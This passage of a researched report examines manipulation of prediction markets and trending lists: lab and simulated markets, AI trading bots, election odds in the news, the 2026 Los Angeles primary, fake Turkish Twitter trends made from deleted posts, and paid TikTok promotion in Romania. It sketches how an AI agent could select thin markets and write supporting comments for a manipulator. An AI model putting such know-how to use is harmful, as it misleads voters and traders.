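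A manipulator can also overwhelm traders who are paying attention. Deck and colleagues designed a laboratory market that strongly favoured the manipulator. Eight traders each received a hint, correct two times out of three, about whether an asset was worth 0 or 100. In 16 of the 20 rounds, a manipulator also took part. He knew the asset's value and had a third of all the money. He couldn't keep his trading profits, and earned money only when outside forecasters bet on the wrong value.

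In two sessions without manipulators, average prices followed the best estimate possible from the eight hints, with correlations of 0.69 and 0.59. In the session with manipulators, the correlation was 0.02. Forecasters who had taken part before did no better than guessing, and inexperienced ones did worse.

The manipulators also made a trading profit in almost 70% of their rounds, while the ordinary traders lost 9% of their money on average. This doesn't fit well with the theory that informed traders profit at a manipulator's expense. But these manipulators knew the answer, unlike most people who might want to move a market. The result also comes from one session with one group of eight traders.

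Forecasters could see the price and also the offers to buy and sell that nobody had yet accepted. The manipulators took part in 57% of trades but made only 22% of the offers, so the open offers still reflected what the other traders knew. The forecasters who earned the most used those offers and gave little weight to the price. Someone who sees only the market's odds in a news story can't see the offers.

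*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated market to show how a manipulator's effect on the price depends on his share of the money. The market has 100 well-informed traders and one rich trader whose estimate is wrong and never changes. Each trader's order is proportional to her money times the difference between her estimate and the price. The price settles where the orders cancel out, so it is an average of all the estimates, weighted by money. If the rich trader has a share ρ of the money and his estimate is wrong by Δ, the price is wrong by ρΔ. This is the formula for fake ratings from the beginning of this report, with shares of money instead of reviews.

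In the simulation, the rich trader needed about 40% of the money to distort the price meaningfully, but a deliberate manipulator could need much less. The trader's estimate was only 10 points too high, so 40% of the money moved the price by about 4 points. Someone who wants to move the price and doesn't care about losses would buy at almost any price, as if he were certain of the outcome. If the true chance is 50%, he trades as if it were 50 points higher, and 10% of the money is enough to move the price by 5 points.

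Herding makes this worse. If the other traders give equal weight to the truth and the market price in their estimates, they resist the manipulator half as strongly, and the same 10% of the money moves the price by about 9 points for as long as he keeps it in the market. Smart and colleagues also simulated how fast a price recovers. Weak or moderate herding made little difference to the speed, but when traders relied entirely on the price, the error lasted longer and the price began to swing back and forth. The simulated traders are probably better at correcting errors than real ones because, unlike the 27 people in a small Manifold market, each of them receives a fresh, unbiased hint about the truth in every round.

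Moving the price costs more in a deep market, but the change might also last longer. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest two reasons, which they could not afford to test: reversing an expensive trade also takes a lot of money, and other traders may assume that anyone who spends so much knows something they don't. A market's size is therefore a better guide to how much it costs to move the price than to how quickly the price will recover.

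Some thin markets do attract attention. *How I Learned To Stop Trusting Prediction Markets and Love the Arbitrage* describes a flawed Manifold market on how Kamala Harris's choice of running mate would affect her chances of winning. Prominent commentators cited the market soon after it appeared.

### AI traders

Automated traders were already common on Manifold during the main experiment. According to Rasooly and Rozzi, bots that look for mispriced markets do a large part of the trading there. The effects of the pushes still lasted for weeks, so these bots were not enough to correct them. But the researchers did not separate the bots' trades from people's, and prices might have recovered even more slowly without the bots. The bots date from early 2024, and current AI models are far better at researching a question.

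A bot can easily detect a 5-point jump in a price, but it is harder to tell whether the jump was justified. A bot that reverses every unexplained jump will sometimes trade against a person who has real news, and lose money. To avoid this, it needs its own estimate of the odds, accurate to within a few points. One easy way to get an estimate is to find the same question on another site, though most of the 817 markets had no match on Metaculus.

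AI could make independent estimates much cheaper. Westwood's agent completed a survey for about five cents. If a forecast cost the same, a bot could profit from a correction worth ten cents, but only if it limited itself to markets where the price had just jumped. If it checked every market and one in twenty was mispriced, it would spend a dollar to find each ten-cent correction. It would also have to leave its stake in the market until the question was answered, which can take months. AI is likely to speed up correction first in markets with larger sums, where the forecast costs no more and the profit is bigger.

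AI reduces the work of manipulating markets but not the money needed. The researchers pushed 556 markets for at most $2 of mana each, or about $1,100 in total, but choosing the markets and placing the trades took them five months. An AI agent could do both much faster, and could pick the markets where correction is least likely. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* used an AI model, Opus 5, to collect the price histories of Manifold's finished yes-or-no markets through the site's API. A manipulator could use the same API to list open markets in which nobody had traded that day.

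An agent could also vary the size of each push and repeat it when the price started to recover, which Rasooly and Rozzi deliberately avoided doing. They suggest that well-chosen comments might move prices too, and a language model could write those. Comments justifying the manipulator's trades would give other traders a reason to accept the new price.

Deck and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment by Veiga and Vorsatz with a simple robot trader that had no information about the asset and always bought early and sold late. The robot raised the average price in some markets where the asset was worth little, but it did not significantly change the final price. It made money, while the human traders lost some. A robot that kept buying might affect the final price more, but it would have to hold its shares and would probably lose money.

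Bots that use the same model will tend to make the same mistakes, so more AI traders would not necessarily mean more independent opinions. A bot that searches the web for evidence may also find the market's own odds and include them in its forecast. Using the odds this way raises λ in Rasooly and Rozzi's model, so a market full of such bots could have heavy trading and still be slow to correct a false price.

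## Election odds reported as news

The false prices on Manifold probably misled few people, since hardly anyone was watching most of those markets. Election odds have a far larger audience. CNN, CNBC and Fox News show prices from Kalshi, and Dow Jones and Substack have deals with its rival Polymarket, according to Semafor. The two companies have also paid hundreds of social media influencers to post odds. Anyone who moves one of these prices can reach people who have never placed a bet. In at least one election, reaching those people was the stated reason for trying to move the price.

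### Berlin, Intrade and a French trader

In 1999 the newspaper Tagesspiegel published daily prices from a small market on Berlin's state election. The price of each party's contract represented its expected share of the vote, and the Free Democrats were at 4.23%. Free Systems quotes an email in which the party's local headquarters asked members to buy its contracts. The headquarters wrote that many citizens took the prices for poll results, so it was important for the party's price to rise in the last days of the campaign. Parties generally need 5% of the vote to win seats in Berlin, so a slightly higher price could have reassured supporters that they were not wasting their votes.

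The email makes the motive clear, but it gives only the price before members bought, so it doesn't show whether the plan worked. Identity checks would not have stopped the plan, because the buyers would all have been real people.

On the morning of 23 October 2012, two weeks before the American presidential election, a trader placed a large order for contracts on a Mitt Romney win on Intrade, a prediction market. The price jumped from just under 41 cents to nearly 49, so a race that Barack Obama had been leading briefly looked like a tie. The price soon fell back, and news organisations barely noticed. Nobody knows the trader's motive, which may have been to make headlines, or the trader may just have placed a big bet carelessly.

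A French trader drew wide attention in 2024 by betting $45 million on Donald Trump. Smart and colleagues write that this temporarily pushed up Trump's odds on Polymarket. On 24 October, according to Cryptonewz (2024), Trump was at 62.5% on Polymarket, 59% on Kalshi and 58% on two other sites. If the bets had no effect on the other sites, they had raised his odds on Polymarket by roughly four points. But Polymarket had by far the most money, and traders elsewhere may have been copying its prices, in which case the effect was larger.

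The trader was more likely trying to make money than running an influence campaign, a possibility The Wall Street Journal raised. He had commissioned his own polls, which someone who only wanted a headline would have had little reason to do. One observer quoted by Cryptonewz also noted that the accounts used limit orders, which buy only at a chosen price or better, whereas someone trying to inflate the odds would keep buying as the price rose. Polymarket said it had found no attempt at manipulation, though it had an interest in saying so.

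For people reading the odds, his motive mattered less than whether he was right. If his polls were good, his money made the price more accurate. Koleman Strumpf, the economist who helped run the Iowa trades in 2000, told CoinDesk (2024) that Polymarket was summarising "smart money" views well, and that stock traders also seemed to see a slight edge for Trump. Trump's victory doesn't settle the question, because it is about as consistent with a 58% chance as with 62.5%.

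### The Los Angeles primary

The June 2026 primary for mayor of Los Angeles caused more trouble than any of these, although apparently nobody managed to hold the odds at a false level. The top two candidates would advance to a November runoff. Michigan Public's *Kalshi and Polymarket crack down on paid influencers claiming election fraud* (2026) reports that in the days before the vote, both Kalshi and Polymarket favoured Spencer Pratt for second place, although the largest polls of likely voters showed him third. Evans suggests in *Pratt Falls to Third in LA Mayor Race* that traders mistook the attention a celebrity attracts for support.

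Pratt was second after the first night of counting. But many Californians vote by mail, officials take days to count those ballots, and the later ones tend to favour Democrats. Traders allowed for this, and on 3 June, while Pratt still led Nithya Raman in the count, his odds fell by 26 points, according to Octagon AI (2026). By the following Sunday, with 78% of votes counted, he led her by 27.3% to 26.2%, yet traders on Kalshi put her chance of advancing at 99%. The Associated Press called second place for her the next day.

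The odds had therefore been misleading before the vote and very accurate during the count, and influencers used the accurate odds as evidence of fraud. A day after the election, one shared a Polymarket graph of Pratt's falling odds with half a million followers and claimed that officials would keep counting until he lost. Another shared Kalshi's odds and asked whether California was cheating. Both posts carried a "paid partnership" label. The fall had an innocent explanation, the uncounted ballots, but a graph of odds doesn't show why traders changed their minds.

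Kalshi and Polymarket have offered influencers as much as $500 a post, two former employees told Michigan Public. Emerson Brooking, who studies disinformation at the Atlantic Council, points out that when the odds turn out wrong, a paid influencer does better to allege fraud than to admit that the betting site made a mistake. Kalshi asked for several posts to be taken down after reporters asked about them. Millions of people had seen the posts before they came down, according to a letter from Senator Padilla's office (2026).

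### Whether bad bets correct themselves

The platforms' main defence is that manipulators lose money. Kalshi's general counsel, Rick Heaslip, says that if someone tries to manipulate a busy market with strong traders, "the pricing will snap back, and you'll simply lose money" (Levy, 2026, *Midterm elections shaping up as big business for gamblers*). After the Median affair, a Kalshi spokesman similarly called election markets a filter for misinformation because traders who act on bad information lose money.

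Kalshi also says that in a market on the Los Angeles primary, a trader put more than a million dollars on Pratt and moved the odds for only nine seconds. The claim comes from the company's own study. Michigan Public, which reported it in August, gives only the headline result and not the size of the move, so it's hard to know how impressive this is. If the odds shifted by half a cent, the quick reversal mostly shows that plenty of people were already offering to sell, whereas a ten-cent shift would show that other traders had recognised it as a mistake.

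A price that recovers quickly after a push can also still be wrong, because it returns to what the other traders believe, and before the primary they overestimated Pratt's chances. Traders can filter out false information only if they can recognize it. Few of them reacted to Median's poll of the mayoral race, but Wedgewood's invented polls got past professional polling aggregators for months, and traders who relied on the aggregators' averages would have absorbed the false numbers too.

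Kalshi also says that events it prices at 60% happen nearly 60% of the time. That is good evidence that its odds are useful on average, but it can't rule out manipulation of particular markets. If somebody had raised one in twenty of those prices to 60% from a true chance of 55%, and the rest were accurate, events priced at 60% would still happen 59.75% of the time.

Critics mostly worry about what happens before a manipulator loses money. Wealthy partisans may not care about the loss. Ben Schiffrin of Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter financial regulation, says an outside bet could turn a candidate into the front-runner "for no reason". His colleague Amanda Fischer thinks regulators should ban election markets because the damage to an election would be irreversible.

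Some of the critics' evidence is weaker than it sounds. Camerer's false bets at the racetrack had no lasting effect on the odds, although Eric Talley, a law professor at Columbia, told Levy that one large bet in the experiment led others to back the same horse. The Manifold experiment is much stronger evidence for the critics, but it concerns small markets, and Heaslip specifically described a large one. How much the disagreement matters in practice depends on how many election markets are large.

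### Who set the midterm odds

In August 2026, most betting markets on that year's congressional races had attracted little money. *Gambling on Democracy* (2026), a briefing from the nonprofit research group Anti-Corruption Data Collective, covers 7,466 of these markets. People had bet $133 million on them by 10 August, but 95% of Kalshi's volume was in 50 of the 470 races, and 87% of the markets had a volume of less than $10,000. The group's press release, *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms* (2026), applies the same 87% to a wider category that includes larger markets with very few traders, so the share below $10,000 may be somewhat lower.

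In 69% of the small markets that had orders waiting at the time, $100 would have moved the price by at least 5 cents. That is about fifty times what a similar move cost on Manifold, but almost anyone could still afford it.

The group could study individual traders only on Polymarket, where every trade is public but listed under a wallet number instead of a name. The top 1% of wallets, about 400, accounted for 68% of the volume in congressional markets. Ten wallets accounted for 17% and together bet on 426 of the 470 seats. One person can own several wallets, so even fewer people may have been involved.

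Trading volume is a poor measure of influence, so these figures are less alarming than they look next to the simulation by Smart and colleagues, in which the price is an average of traders' estimates weighted by their money. A market maker, who constantly offers to buy at 49 cents and sell at 51, can account for a huge share of the trading without holding any opinion about the election. The group's wallet figures include this trading because they count both sides of each trade. Ten wallets active in nine-tenths of all races are more likely to belong to market makers or bots than to partisans trying to help a candidate. The top 1% also had a larger share in 2024, at 83%.

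The small number of traders in most markets is a better reason for caution. Four-fifths of the Polymarket markets had 100 wallets or fewer, and only ten had reached 1,000, roughly the number of respondents in a typical poll. A market can be accurate with fewer people than a poll because it needs informed traders rather than a representative sample. But in a race with little polling and a few dozen bettors, nobody may have both the knowledge and the money to correct a false price.

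### The November results

Americans had bet more than $1.48 billion on the 3 November elections by the time they voted, according to Reuters' *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026). Prediction markets had favoured the Democrats, who won both the House and the Senate. One place where the markets were clearly wrong was South Carolina, where the Democrat Annie Andrews beat Darline Graham. Their earlier record was mixed. Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal on surprises that year in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin.

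A person familiar with Polymarket told Reuters that its forecasts were about 98% accurate, but most American seats are safe. If 400 of 470 races are safe, someone who calls those correctly and tosses a coin for the rest will be right about 93% of the time.

Comparing markets with other forecasts is fairer. Williams (2026), in *Prediction markets vs. polls*, found that markets largely beat late polls at picking the winners of several key races. A New York Times analysis, quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), covered more of the campaign and found that, for most of it, markets did no better than forecasts built from polls and other indicators. Markets pulled ahead only near election day, when the polls had become stale.

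This suggests that for much of the year traders relied largely on the same polls as the forecasters. Polls and odds were both badly wrong in Wisconsin's primary, and Eddie Vale, a strategist for the winning candidate there, accuses the markets of "reacting belatedly to public information". A reader who sees a candidate ahead in the polls and then in the odds may take one as confirmation of the other, when the odds may mostly reflect the polls. This mistake is called correlation neglect, and it can happen even if nobody has tampered with either number.

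After the vote, CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds* described an analysis which found that the top 1% of accounts took 91% of the profits, about $23 million, and that more than half of all accounts lost money. This pattern fits the theory that informed traders profit from others' mistakes. It would also appear if a few rich bettors had backed Democrats everywhere and got lucky that night, since close races tend to go to the same party.

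### What readers take from the odds

Nobody has shown that displaying odds changes how people vote. Free Systems calls the evidence scant, and the turnout experiments it cites, described earlier, showed people polls rather than odds. Odds could have a different effect because they look very different from polls when a race is close.

Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth, told Michigan Public that people often confuse a candidate's chance of winning with her share of the vote. If a candidate's expected lead is 2 points, with a typical error of 4 points either way, her chance of winning is about 69%. Someone who reads this as her share of the vote will expect a landslide. If she then wins or loses by 51% to 49%, he may wonder whether some of her votes went missing.

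In the same example, each extra point of lead adds about 10 points to the odds, so pushing the odds up by 5 points implies a change of only half a point in the expected lead. How much harm this does depends heavily on how readers interpret the odds. A reader who understands them will hardly change her view of the race, but one who mistakes them for vote shares will think that 5% of the electorate has switched sides.

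Donors and campaign staff probably understand odds better, but they have more reason to act on them. Defi Rate's *Prediction Market Odds Are Shaping Political Narratives, Raising Manipulation Questions* describes how news of a market swing can spread from social media to cable news, and how campaigns can then cite it to donors as proof of momentum. McMorrow's account of her fundraising after a fake poll shows why this could matter, though nobody has documented a candidate losing donors because of manipulated odds.

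The clearest evidence about voters is a survey reported in Democracy Docket's *Election officials warn of the casino-ification of voting* (2026), in which more than a third of likely voters said they would trust the election less if the result contradicted the odds. The Partnership for Large Election Jurisdictions, a network of election officials who have to deal with fraud claims, commissioned or conducted the survey as part of its warnings about betting. People may react differently to a real result than they say they would to an imaginary one, especially if their own candidate wins.

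If the answers are even roughly sincere, accurate odds are enough to give some voters a reason to doubt election results, because favourites sometimes lose. Suppose 20 races each have a favourite with an 80% chance. On average four favourites will lose, and the chance that all of them win is only about 1%. Every honest election season will therefore produce upsets. A manipulator trying to discredit an election could create more upsets by raising the odds of a likely loser just before the vote.

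### Distrust without manipulation

Trusting a market too little can also do damage. *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets*, published in *Management Science*, reports an experiment in which people acting as managers chose policies with the help of market prices. When some traders were manipulators, the managers made too little use of the information that the prices still contained. Managers who suspected manipulation also trusted the market less and chose worse policies, even when there was no manipulation.

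The loss comes from giving an honest signal too little weight. Suppose a manager should close a factory if the chance of a slump is above 70%. Her own guess is 50%, and the market price correctly implies 80%. She would close the factory if she fully trusted the price, but if suspicion makes her move only halfway toward it, she ends up at 65% and wrongly keeps the factory open, even though every trader was honest.

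These managers made the opposite mistake from the voters in the survey, who would doubt an election before they doubted the odds. They also did worse than the observers studied by Oprea and colleagues, whose guesses stayed accurate when some traders tried to mislead them. Distrusting prices is sometimes right, as it was for the forecasters in Deck and colleagues' laboratory market. But it can also lead people to ignore accurate prices, and someone who wants them to ignore an unwelcome price may only need to start a rumour about it.

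Free Systems expects most of the harm from election markets to come this way, with accusations of foreign interference outweighing any effect of a false price on votes. In a small example after the midterms, the New York Times raised questions about a Polymarket trader's winning bets on Senate races. Abrams (2026), in *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory in NYT's 'suspicious' election betting*, then examined the trader's public record and found a broader history of bets that suggested other explanations. The suspicion was of inside information, not manipulation, but a reader who saw only the first story would have had the same reason to distrust the price.

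### Rules for showing and policing odds

The simplest proposal is for news organisations to report only well-traded markets. Free Systems compares two contracts on Kalshi. Moving the price of the contract on JD Vance winning the 2028 presidential election from 30 to 33 cents would have cost a little over $30,000, while a contract on that year's Senate race in Ohio would have been very cheap to move. A newsroom could report the Vance contract and ignore the Ohio one.

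News reports should not rely on trading volume to judge a market's odds. Traders can inflate volume by buying from and selling to themselves, known as wash trading, and platforms count volume in different ways. Fortune (2024) reported that Polymarket claimed $2.7 billion in trading on the 2024 presidential race, while one analysis of the underlying transactions found about $1.75 billion. One reason for the gap was that the site apparently counted a one-cent share as a dollar of volume.

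The cost of moving the price is a better test, but it can depend on which candidate's odds a manipulator wants to raise. Shortly before the 2024 election, sellers on Polymarket were offering more than $50 million of Trump contracts and $20 million of Kamala Harris contracts, so it would have been easier to inflate her odds than his. A manipulator also needs much more money than he loses. If the orders for Vance's contract were evenly spread and 30 cents was the right price, the expected loss on the $30,000 push would be about $1,400.

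In September 2024, traders tried and failed to move Polymarket's presidential odds to win a side bet. Protos' *Did a Polymarket trader rig election odds for a side bet?* explains that Polymarket had opened a side market that would pay out according to the price in its main presidential market on 6 September. Traders could win the side bet by moving the main price at the right moment, whatever happened in the election. Naked Capitalism's *A Failed Attempt at Market Manipulation* (2024) estimates that the traders who tried this used about $2.5 million, would have gained about $130,000 on the side bet, and lost only a few thousand dollars when the attempt failed.

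A minimum market size would not have kept the Los Angeles odds off the air. If a million dollars moved that market for only nine seconds, the market was large enough to pass any sensible minimum. Free Systems also advises broadcasters to compare odds with polls and investigate large gaps. That comparison would have raised questions about Pratt's odds, but it would also have cast doubt on Raman's 99% while she trailed in the count, and that price was right. A large gap is a reason to look for an explanation, such as uncounted ballots, before showing the odds.

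Showing an average price instead of the latest one works well against brief manipulation. If a trader raises the odds by 8 points for ten minutes, an average over the past hour rises by 1.3 points and an average over the past day by less than 0.1. The average should give each minute equal weight. An average weighted by trading volume, which Free Systems also suggests, would help a manipulator who trades heavily for a few minutes, because his trades would dominate it.

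Research on five-minute bitcoin contracts, described by Unchained, supports this. Orders surged in the last ten seconds, and the price then usually reversed. The pattern was much weaker in fifteen-minute contracts, and the researchers recommended settling bets on prices from a longer period. However, averaging does little against a push that lasts for days, as many did on Manifold. An average is also slow to reflect real news. An hour after a justified jump of 20 points, a one-day average has risen by less than one point.

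Exchanges could also halt trading after a sudden, unexplained move and reopen with an auction that matches all waiting orders at a single price. This would give other traders in a thin market time to react. On election night, however, most sudden moves are justified. A halt on 3 June would have frozen Pratt's odds at a level that traders already knew was too high, and people alleging fraud would also have had a suspended market to point to. A manipulator could avoid the halt by moving the price one point at a time.

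Position limits cap how much one trader can hold. In the model used by Smart and colleagues, a manipulator who has 10% of the money and buys at any price moves a market priced at 50% by 5 points, and a limit of 2% of the money would reduce this to one point. Before the 2024 election, by contrast, Kalshi's chief executive boasted to Fortune (2024) that it could handle single trades of up to $100 million. A limit would also restrict anyone trying to correct a false price. In a market worth $1,000, a 2% limit is $20, which is too little to pay for any research.

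Limits work only if the exchange knows who its customers are, because five accounts with 2% each have the same effect as one with 10%. Polymarket's American app verifies identities, but its more popular overseas site lets people trade anonymously with cryptocurrency. Exchanges can also punish traders more easily when they know who they are. Kalshi suspended Laurie Buckhout, a Republican candidate for Congress, for three years and fined her for trading on her own race. Another candidate, Moran, had to pay $6,229.30, according to TechSpot's *Kalshi fines candidates for betting on their own elections*. Moran said that what he believed was manipulation on Polymarket inspired him to bet. Identity checks are less effective against a rich supporter with no formal tie to the campaign, who can trade openly and say he expects his candidate to win.

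That defence is also the main obstacle for the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator that oversees these markets. A sincere bettor and a manipulator can place identical orders, so an investigator needs evidence of intent, such as the Berlin email or the French trader's polls. Complaints from losing bettors don't help much. Brattle's *The Challenges of Detecting Event Contract Manipulation* (2026), which is mainly about rigging the events themselves, warns that many of these bettors will wrongly claim foul play. A case that takes a year to prove also comes too late to correct the odds voters saw before an election.

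The CFTC may not be eager to bring such cases. It tried to keep Kalshi out of election betting, lost in court in 2024 and dropped its appeal after Trump took office. Donald Trump Jr. advises both Kalshi and Polymarket. Democracy Docket reported in 2026 that four of the agency's five seats were vacant and that its only commissioner, Mike Selig, was an outspoken supporter of prediction markets. In June 2026, the agency proposed a rule that would exclude elections from the betting it prohibits as gaming. States are trying to act under their own gambling laws, and about half of them ban betting on elections, but the courts have yet to decide whether those laws apply.

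None of these measures addresses the problem in Los Angeles, which was what people said about the odds. Kalshi has since barred its paid influencers from questioning official results and threatened to drop those who allege fraud without evidence, according to a memo quoted in The Straits Times' *Prediction markets open new front for US election misinformation* (2026). Polymarket removed the "paid partnership" label from two influencers' posts but didn't ask anyone to delete them, so readers could still see the claims without learning that the company had sponsored them. Neither company's rules cover the many people who will post the same graphs without being paid.

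## Fake trends in Turkey and Romania

Holding a market price at a false level ties up money for as long as the price stays there. A social network's trending list can be much cheaper to distort. It ranks topics by how suddenly activity has risen, so a burst of a few minutes may be enough. Networks rank topics this way because a list based on total posts would have the same football clubs and pop stars at the top every day.

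Twitter, which became X in 2023, has never published its exact formula for trends. *Effects of Algorithmic Trend Promotion* (Schlessinger, Garimella and colleagues, 2023) quotes the company's description, which mentions the volume of posts, the diversity of the people posting and "organic volume increases above the norm". In a simplified version, a topic's score is its number of posts in the past five minutes divided by the usual number. A football club that usually gets 2,000 posts and now gets 2,200 scores 1.1. A new slogan that usually gets one post and now gets 400 scores 400, so it ranks above the club with fewer than a fifth as many posts. Someone who reads the list as a ranking of the most popular topics will wrongly conclude that the slogan is more popular than the club.

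### Trends made from deleted posts

*Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues, 2019, last revised in 2021) showed how people in Turkey faked Twitter trends. Astroturfing means making an organised campaign look spontaneous. Someone who controlled thousands of accounts had many of them post a chosen phrase at about the same time, then deleted the posts within minutes. Twitter recalculated its list of trends every five minutes but did not check whether the posts it had counted still existed. In 71% of the cases the researchers could time, the attackers had deleted all their posts before the phrase reached the list. Anyone who clicked on the trend found an almost empty page, which the attackers' customers or curious users then filled.

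The researchers recognised the attacks by their strings of random dictionary words, such as "to organize milk frost deposit panel". To confirm where the posts came from, they signed up a new account for a free-followers scheme they suspected of hijacking accounts. Over six months, the account posted 563 similar word lists about phrases that would soon trend.

They then searched a public archive containing 1% of all tweets, along with notices of deletions. After labelling several thousand trends by hand, they wrote a simple rule. It flags a trend if the archive contains at least four deleted word lists about it (roughly 400 on all of Twitter) and more than 45% of the word lists about it were deleted. They tested the rule on 195 fake trends and 656 others. It found 98.9% of the fakes and flagged none of the others.

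Between June 2015 and September 2019, the rule found 32,895 attacked trends and about 108,000 accounts that had taken part. More detailed data from the summer of 2019 show how much of the list was fake on an average day:

| Trending list | Fake share of the top five | Fake share of the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 47.5% | 26.7% |
| Worldwide | 13.7% | 19.7% |

In Turkey, fake trends made up 68.4% of the top five four days before the rerun of Istanbul's mayoral election in June 2019. These figures are minimums, since a 1% sample misses some attacks and the rule recognises only one kind of attack. Over the four years, fake trends made up only 6.6% of the top 50, because the attackers aimed for the few places that most users see.

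In at least nine cases out of ten, the attack created the trend from nothing instead of boosting a topic people were already discussing. The fake trends typically stayed on the list for 105 minutes, compared with 60 for other trends that entered in the top ten. About 95% of the attacks on hashtags succeeded, although the researchers may have missed small attacks that failed.

Most of the attackers were selling a service. Elmas and colleagues found that about a third of the 6,566 phrases the attackers promoted in 2019 were advertisements, mostly for betting sites. Another 1,219 were appeals to the government, for example to create jobs for food engineers, and 802 were political. The same accounts promoted rival parties. The researchers cite a 2020 BBC report that put the price of a fake trend in one country at about £150, and another report that Twitter was charging $200,000 for an official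 promoted trend in 2013.

The researchers told Twitter about the attacks in July 2019 and again in June 2020. The company acknowledged the problem and promised to pass it on to the relevant team, but the attacks were still going on in February 2021. Twitter had removed many of the accounts, and by July 2020 45% were no longer on the site, but the attackers had brought in new ones.

Deleting accounts also punishes people whose accounts were hijacked. Of the 1,031 accounts the researchers inspected, 486 had recent, original posts and conversations and had apparently been hijacked from real people. The researchers reached 13 of these owners. Some didn't know anyone else was using their account, and others didn't think the problem was big enough to deal with because the posts disappeared so quickly.

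Much less is known about the practice on X since then. *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (2023) still focused on Turkey because of the high volume of attacks there, and described the same sets of accounts taking part in repeated attacks. But the original study relied on free access to Twitter's data, which the company ended in 2023, so outsiders can't easily check whether X has fixed the flaw.

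### What a place on the list is worth

Researchers have used fake trends to measure the effect of real ones. When a topic trends because of an earthquake, nobody can tell whether people are posting because of the trending list or because of the earthquake. The fake Turkish trends had no event behind them. Schlessinger and colleagues studied 418 of them and 75 campaigns from India's 2019 election. Organisers for India's governing party, the BJP, sent volunteers lists of ready-made tweets through WhatsApp groups, and the volunteers posted them at an agreed time. At least 62 of the 75 hashtags trended nationally.

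The researchers excluded the organised tweets and counted new ones from people who didn't follow anyone who had already used the hashtag. These people had probably found it on the trending list. Reaching the list increased these tweets by 60% to 130%, or about one extra tweet a minute. The effect faded quickly, but even if it had lasted for the 105 minutes of a typical fake trend, it would have added only about a hundred tweets. Moving up from the top 50 to the top ten added about 4%, too little to distinguish from chance.

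The true effect may be larger. The method excludes everybody who follows an account that has used the hashtag, whether or not they saw the tweet, and in India one BJP account alone had 17.4 million followers. More importantly, the study counts only people who posted, and leaves out those who read the list and drew a conclusion from it. If one reader in a thousand posts about a trend, an extra tweet a minute means a thousand readers a minute. One of the researchers was a paid consultant to Twitter while the team was revising the paper, though it isn't obvious that Twitter would have wanted a small effect.

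The list also reached people who were less active and had fewer connections than those who got a hashtag from someone they followed. In India, people who found a hashtag on the list introduced it to about 40% of their followers, compared with 20% for the other group. A party gains little from repeating its slogans to supporters who already repeat them to one another, so reaching these new readers may help it more than one would expect from the small number of tweets.

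Some journalists and academics mistook fake trends in Turkey for public opinion. In September 2018, attackers pushed a hashtag meaning "Syrians get out" onto Twitter's trending list. Newspapers discussed it widely, much of the reaction on Twitter was hostile to the slogan, and several academic papers treated it as spontaneous public feeling. In 2019, Turkish media presented "Because they stole", a fake trend about the Istanbul election, as a grassroots movement. A farming company called Çiftlik Bank used the attacks 29 times to make itself look like a growing business. It turned out to be a Ponzi scheme, and its founder fled with $129 million.

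Elmas and colleagues picked these cases because they were striking, so the cases don't show what usually happens. Another fake trend in the study, an advertisement for a café, attracted interest only from the accounts that had promoted it. The Syrian hashtag also doesn't prove that attackers created hostility to refugees, because the attack may only have given people a chance to express what they already felt. Even so, a reporter who cited the trend as proof of a new public mood was relying on a false signal.

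For visible like counts, the closest evidence is still the news-site experiment with false upvotes, which measured how people voted, not whether they came to believe the comments. For recommended feeds, Schlessinger and colleagues cite an audit which found that Twitter's feed amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of seven countries, but the audit did not measure how the extra exposure affected readers' opinions.

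### Călin Georgescu's rise on TikTok

Most of what people see on TikTok comes from a personal feed rather than a single shared list. To get videos into these feeds, a manipulator has to make them look popular in ways that the ranking algorithm rewards, such as through comments and views. Outsiders have trouble measuring how much these videos displace others because no two users see the same feed.

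Romania's presidential campaign ran from 25 October to 24 November 2024. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, was almost unknown weeks before he won the first round with about 23% of the vote. On 6 December, two days before the runoff, the Constitutional Court unanimously annulled the result. The court relied partly on intelligence findings that the government had declassified about Russian influence operations (Albert 2024, *TikTok and the Romanian elections*). The authorities barred Georgescu from the new election, which Nicușor Dan won in May 2025.

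*The Great Data Standoff* (2025), a study of researchers' access to platform data, summarises preliminary evidence of organised promotion gathered by journalists and the intelligence services. According to this evidence, coordinated accounts produced fake engagement and influenced TikTok's search suggestions. At least one campaign paid small influencers, without disclosure, to describe an unnamed ideal candidate. Supporters also promoted political content with livestream gifts, which viewers buy with real money and streamers can exchange for cash.

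*Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025) reports that, according to the intelligence documents, 25,000 fake accounts suddenly became active a few weeks before the vote. Outsiders can't check that number. TikTok has since reported removing six covert influence networks in 2024 that targeted Romanians, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026). This is good evidence that such networks existed, because TikTok can see the accounts and has no reason to exaggerate its own failures. But a count of networks doesn't show how many people they reached or how much each of them helped Georgescu.

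The most detailed evidence about money comes from the criminal case against Bogdan Peșchir, a Romanian businessman whom prosecutors indicted in October 2026 for bribing voters. *Bogdan Peschir, financier of Calin Georgescu's TikTok campaign, indicted for bribing voters* (Pușcaș, 2026) reports that the charges cover 868 TikTok gifts worth $251,065 to 105 users, and six cryptocurrency transfers worth $39,160 to two people. Prosecutors say Peșchir paid influencers to support Georgescu during long livestreams, and that users came to expect gifts from him if they voted for Georgescu.

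The votes of 105 people could not have decided the election, so if the gifts mattered, it was through those people's audiences or by making livestreams more prominent. Mediafax's *Le-am dat șah-mat la TikTok* (2026) describes transcripts in the case file in which Peșchir offered money to the campaign, along with ways to lift its livestreams to the top of TikTok's rankings. The court trying him has not yet decided whether any of this was a crime.

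The total he spent is also unclear. Buciu (2026), in *Stenograme*, reports that an earlier request for his arrest cited a million euros or more, while Georgescu had declared no campaign spending. The indictment's figure of $290,225 is lower, possibly because it includes only the payments that prosecutors think they can prove were bribes.

### Who was behind it, and whether it changed votes

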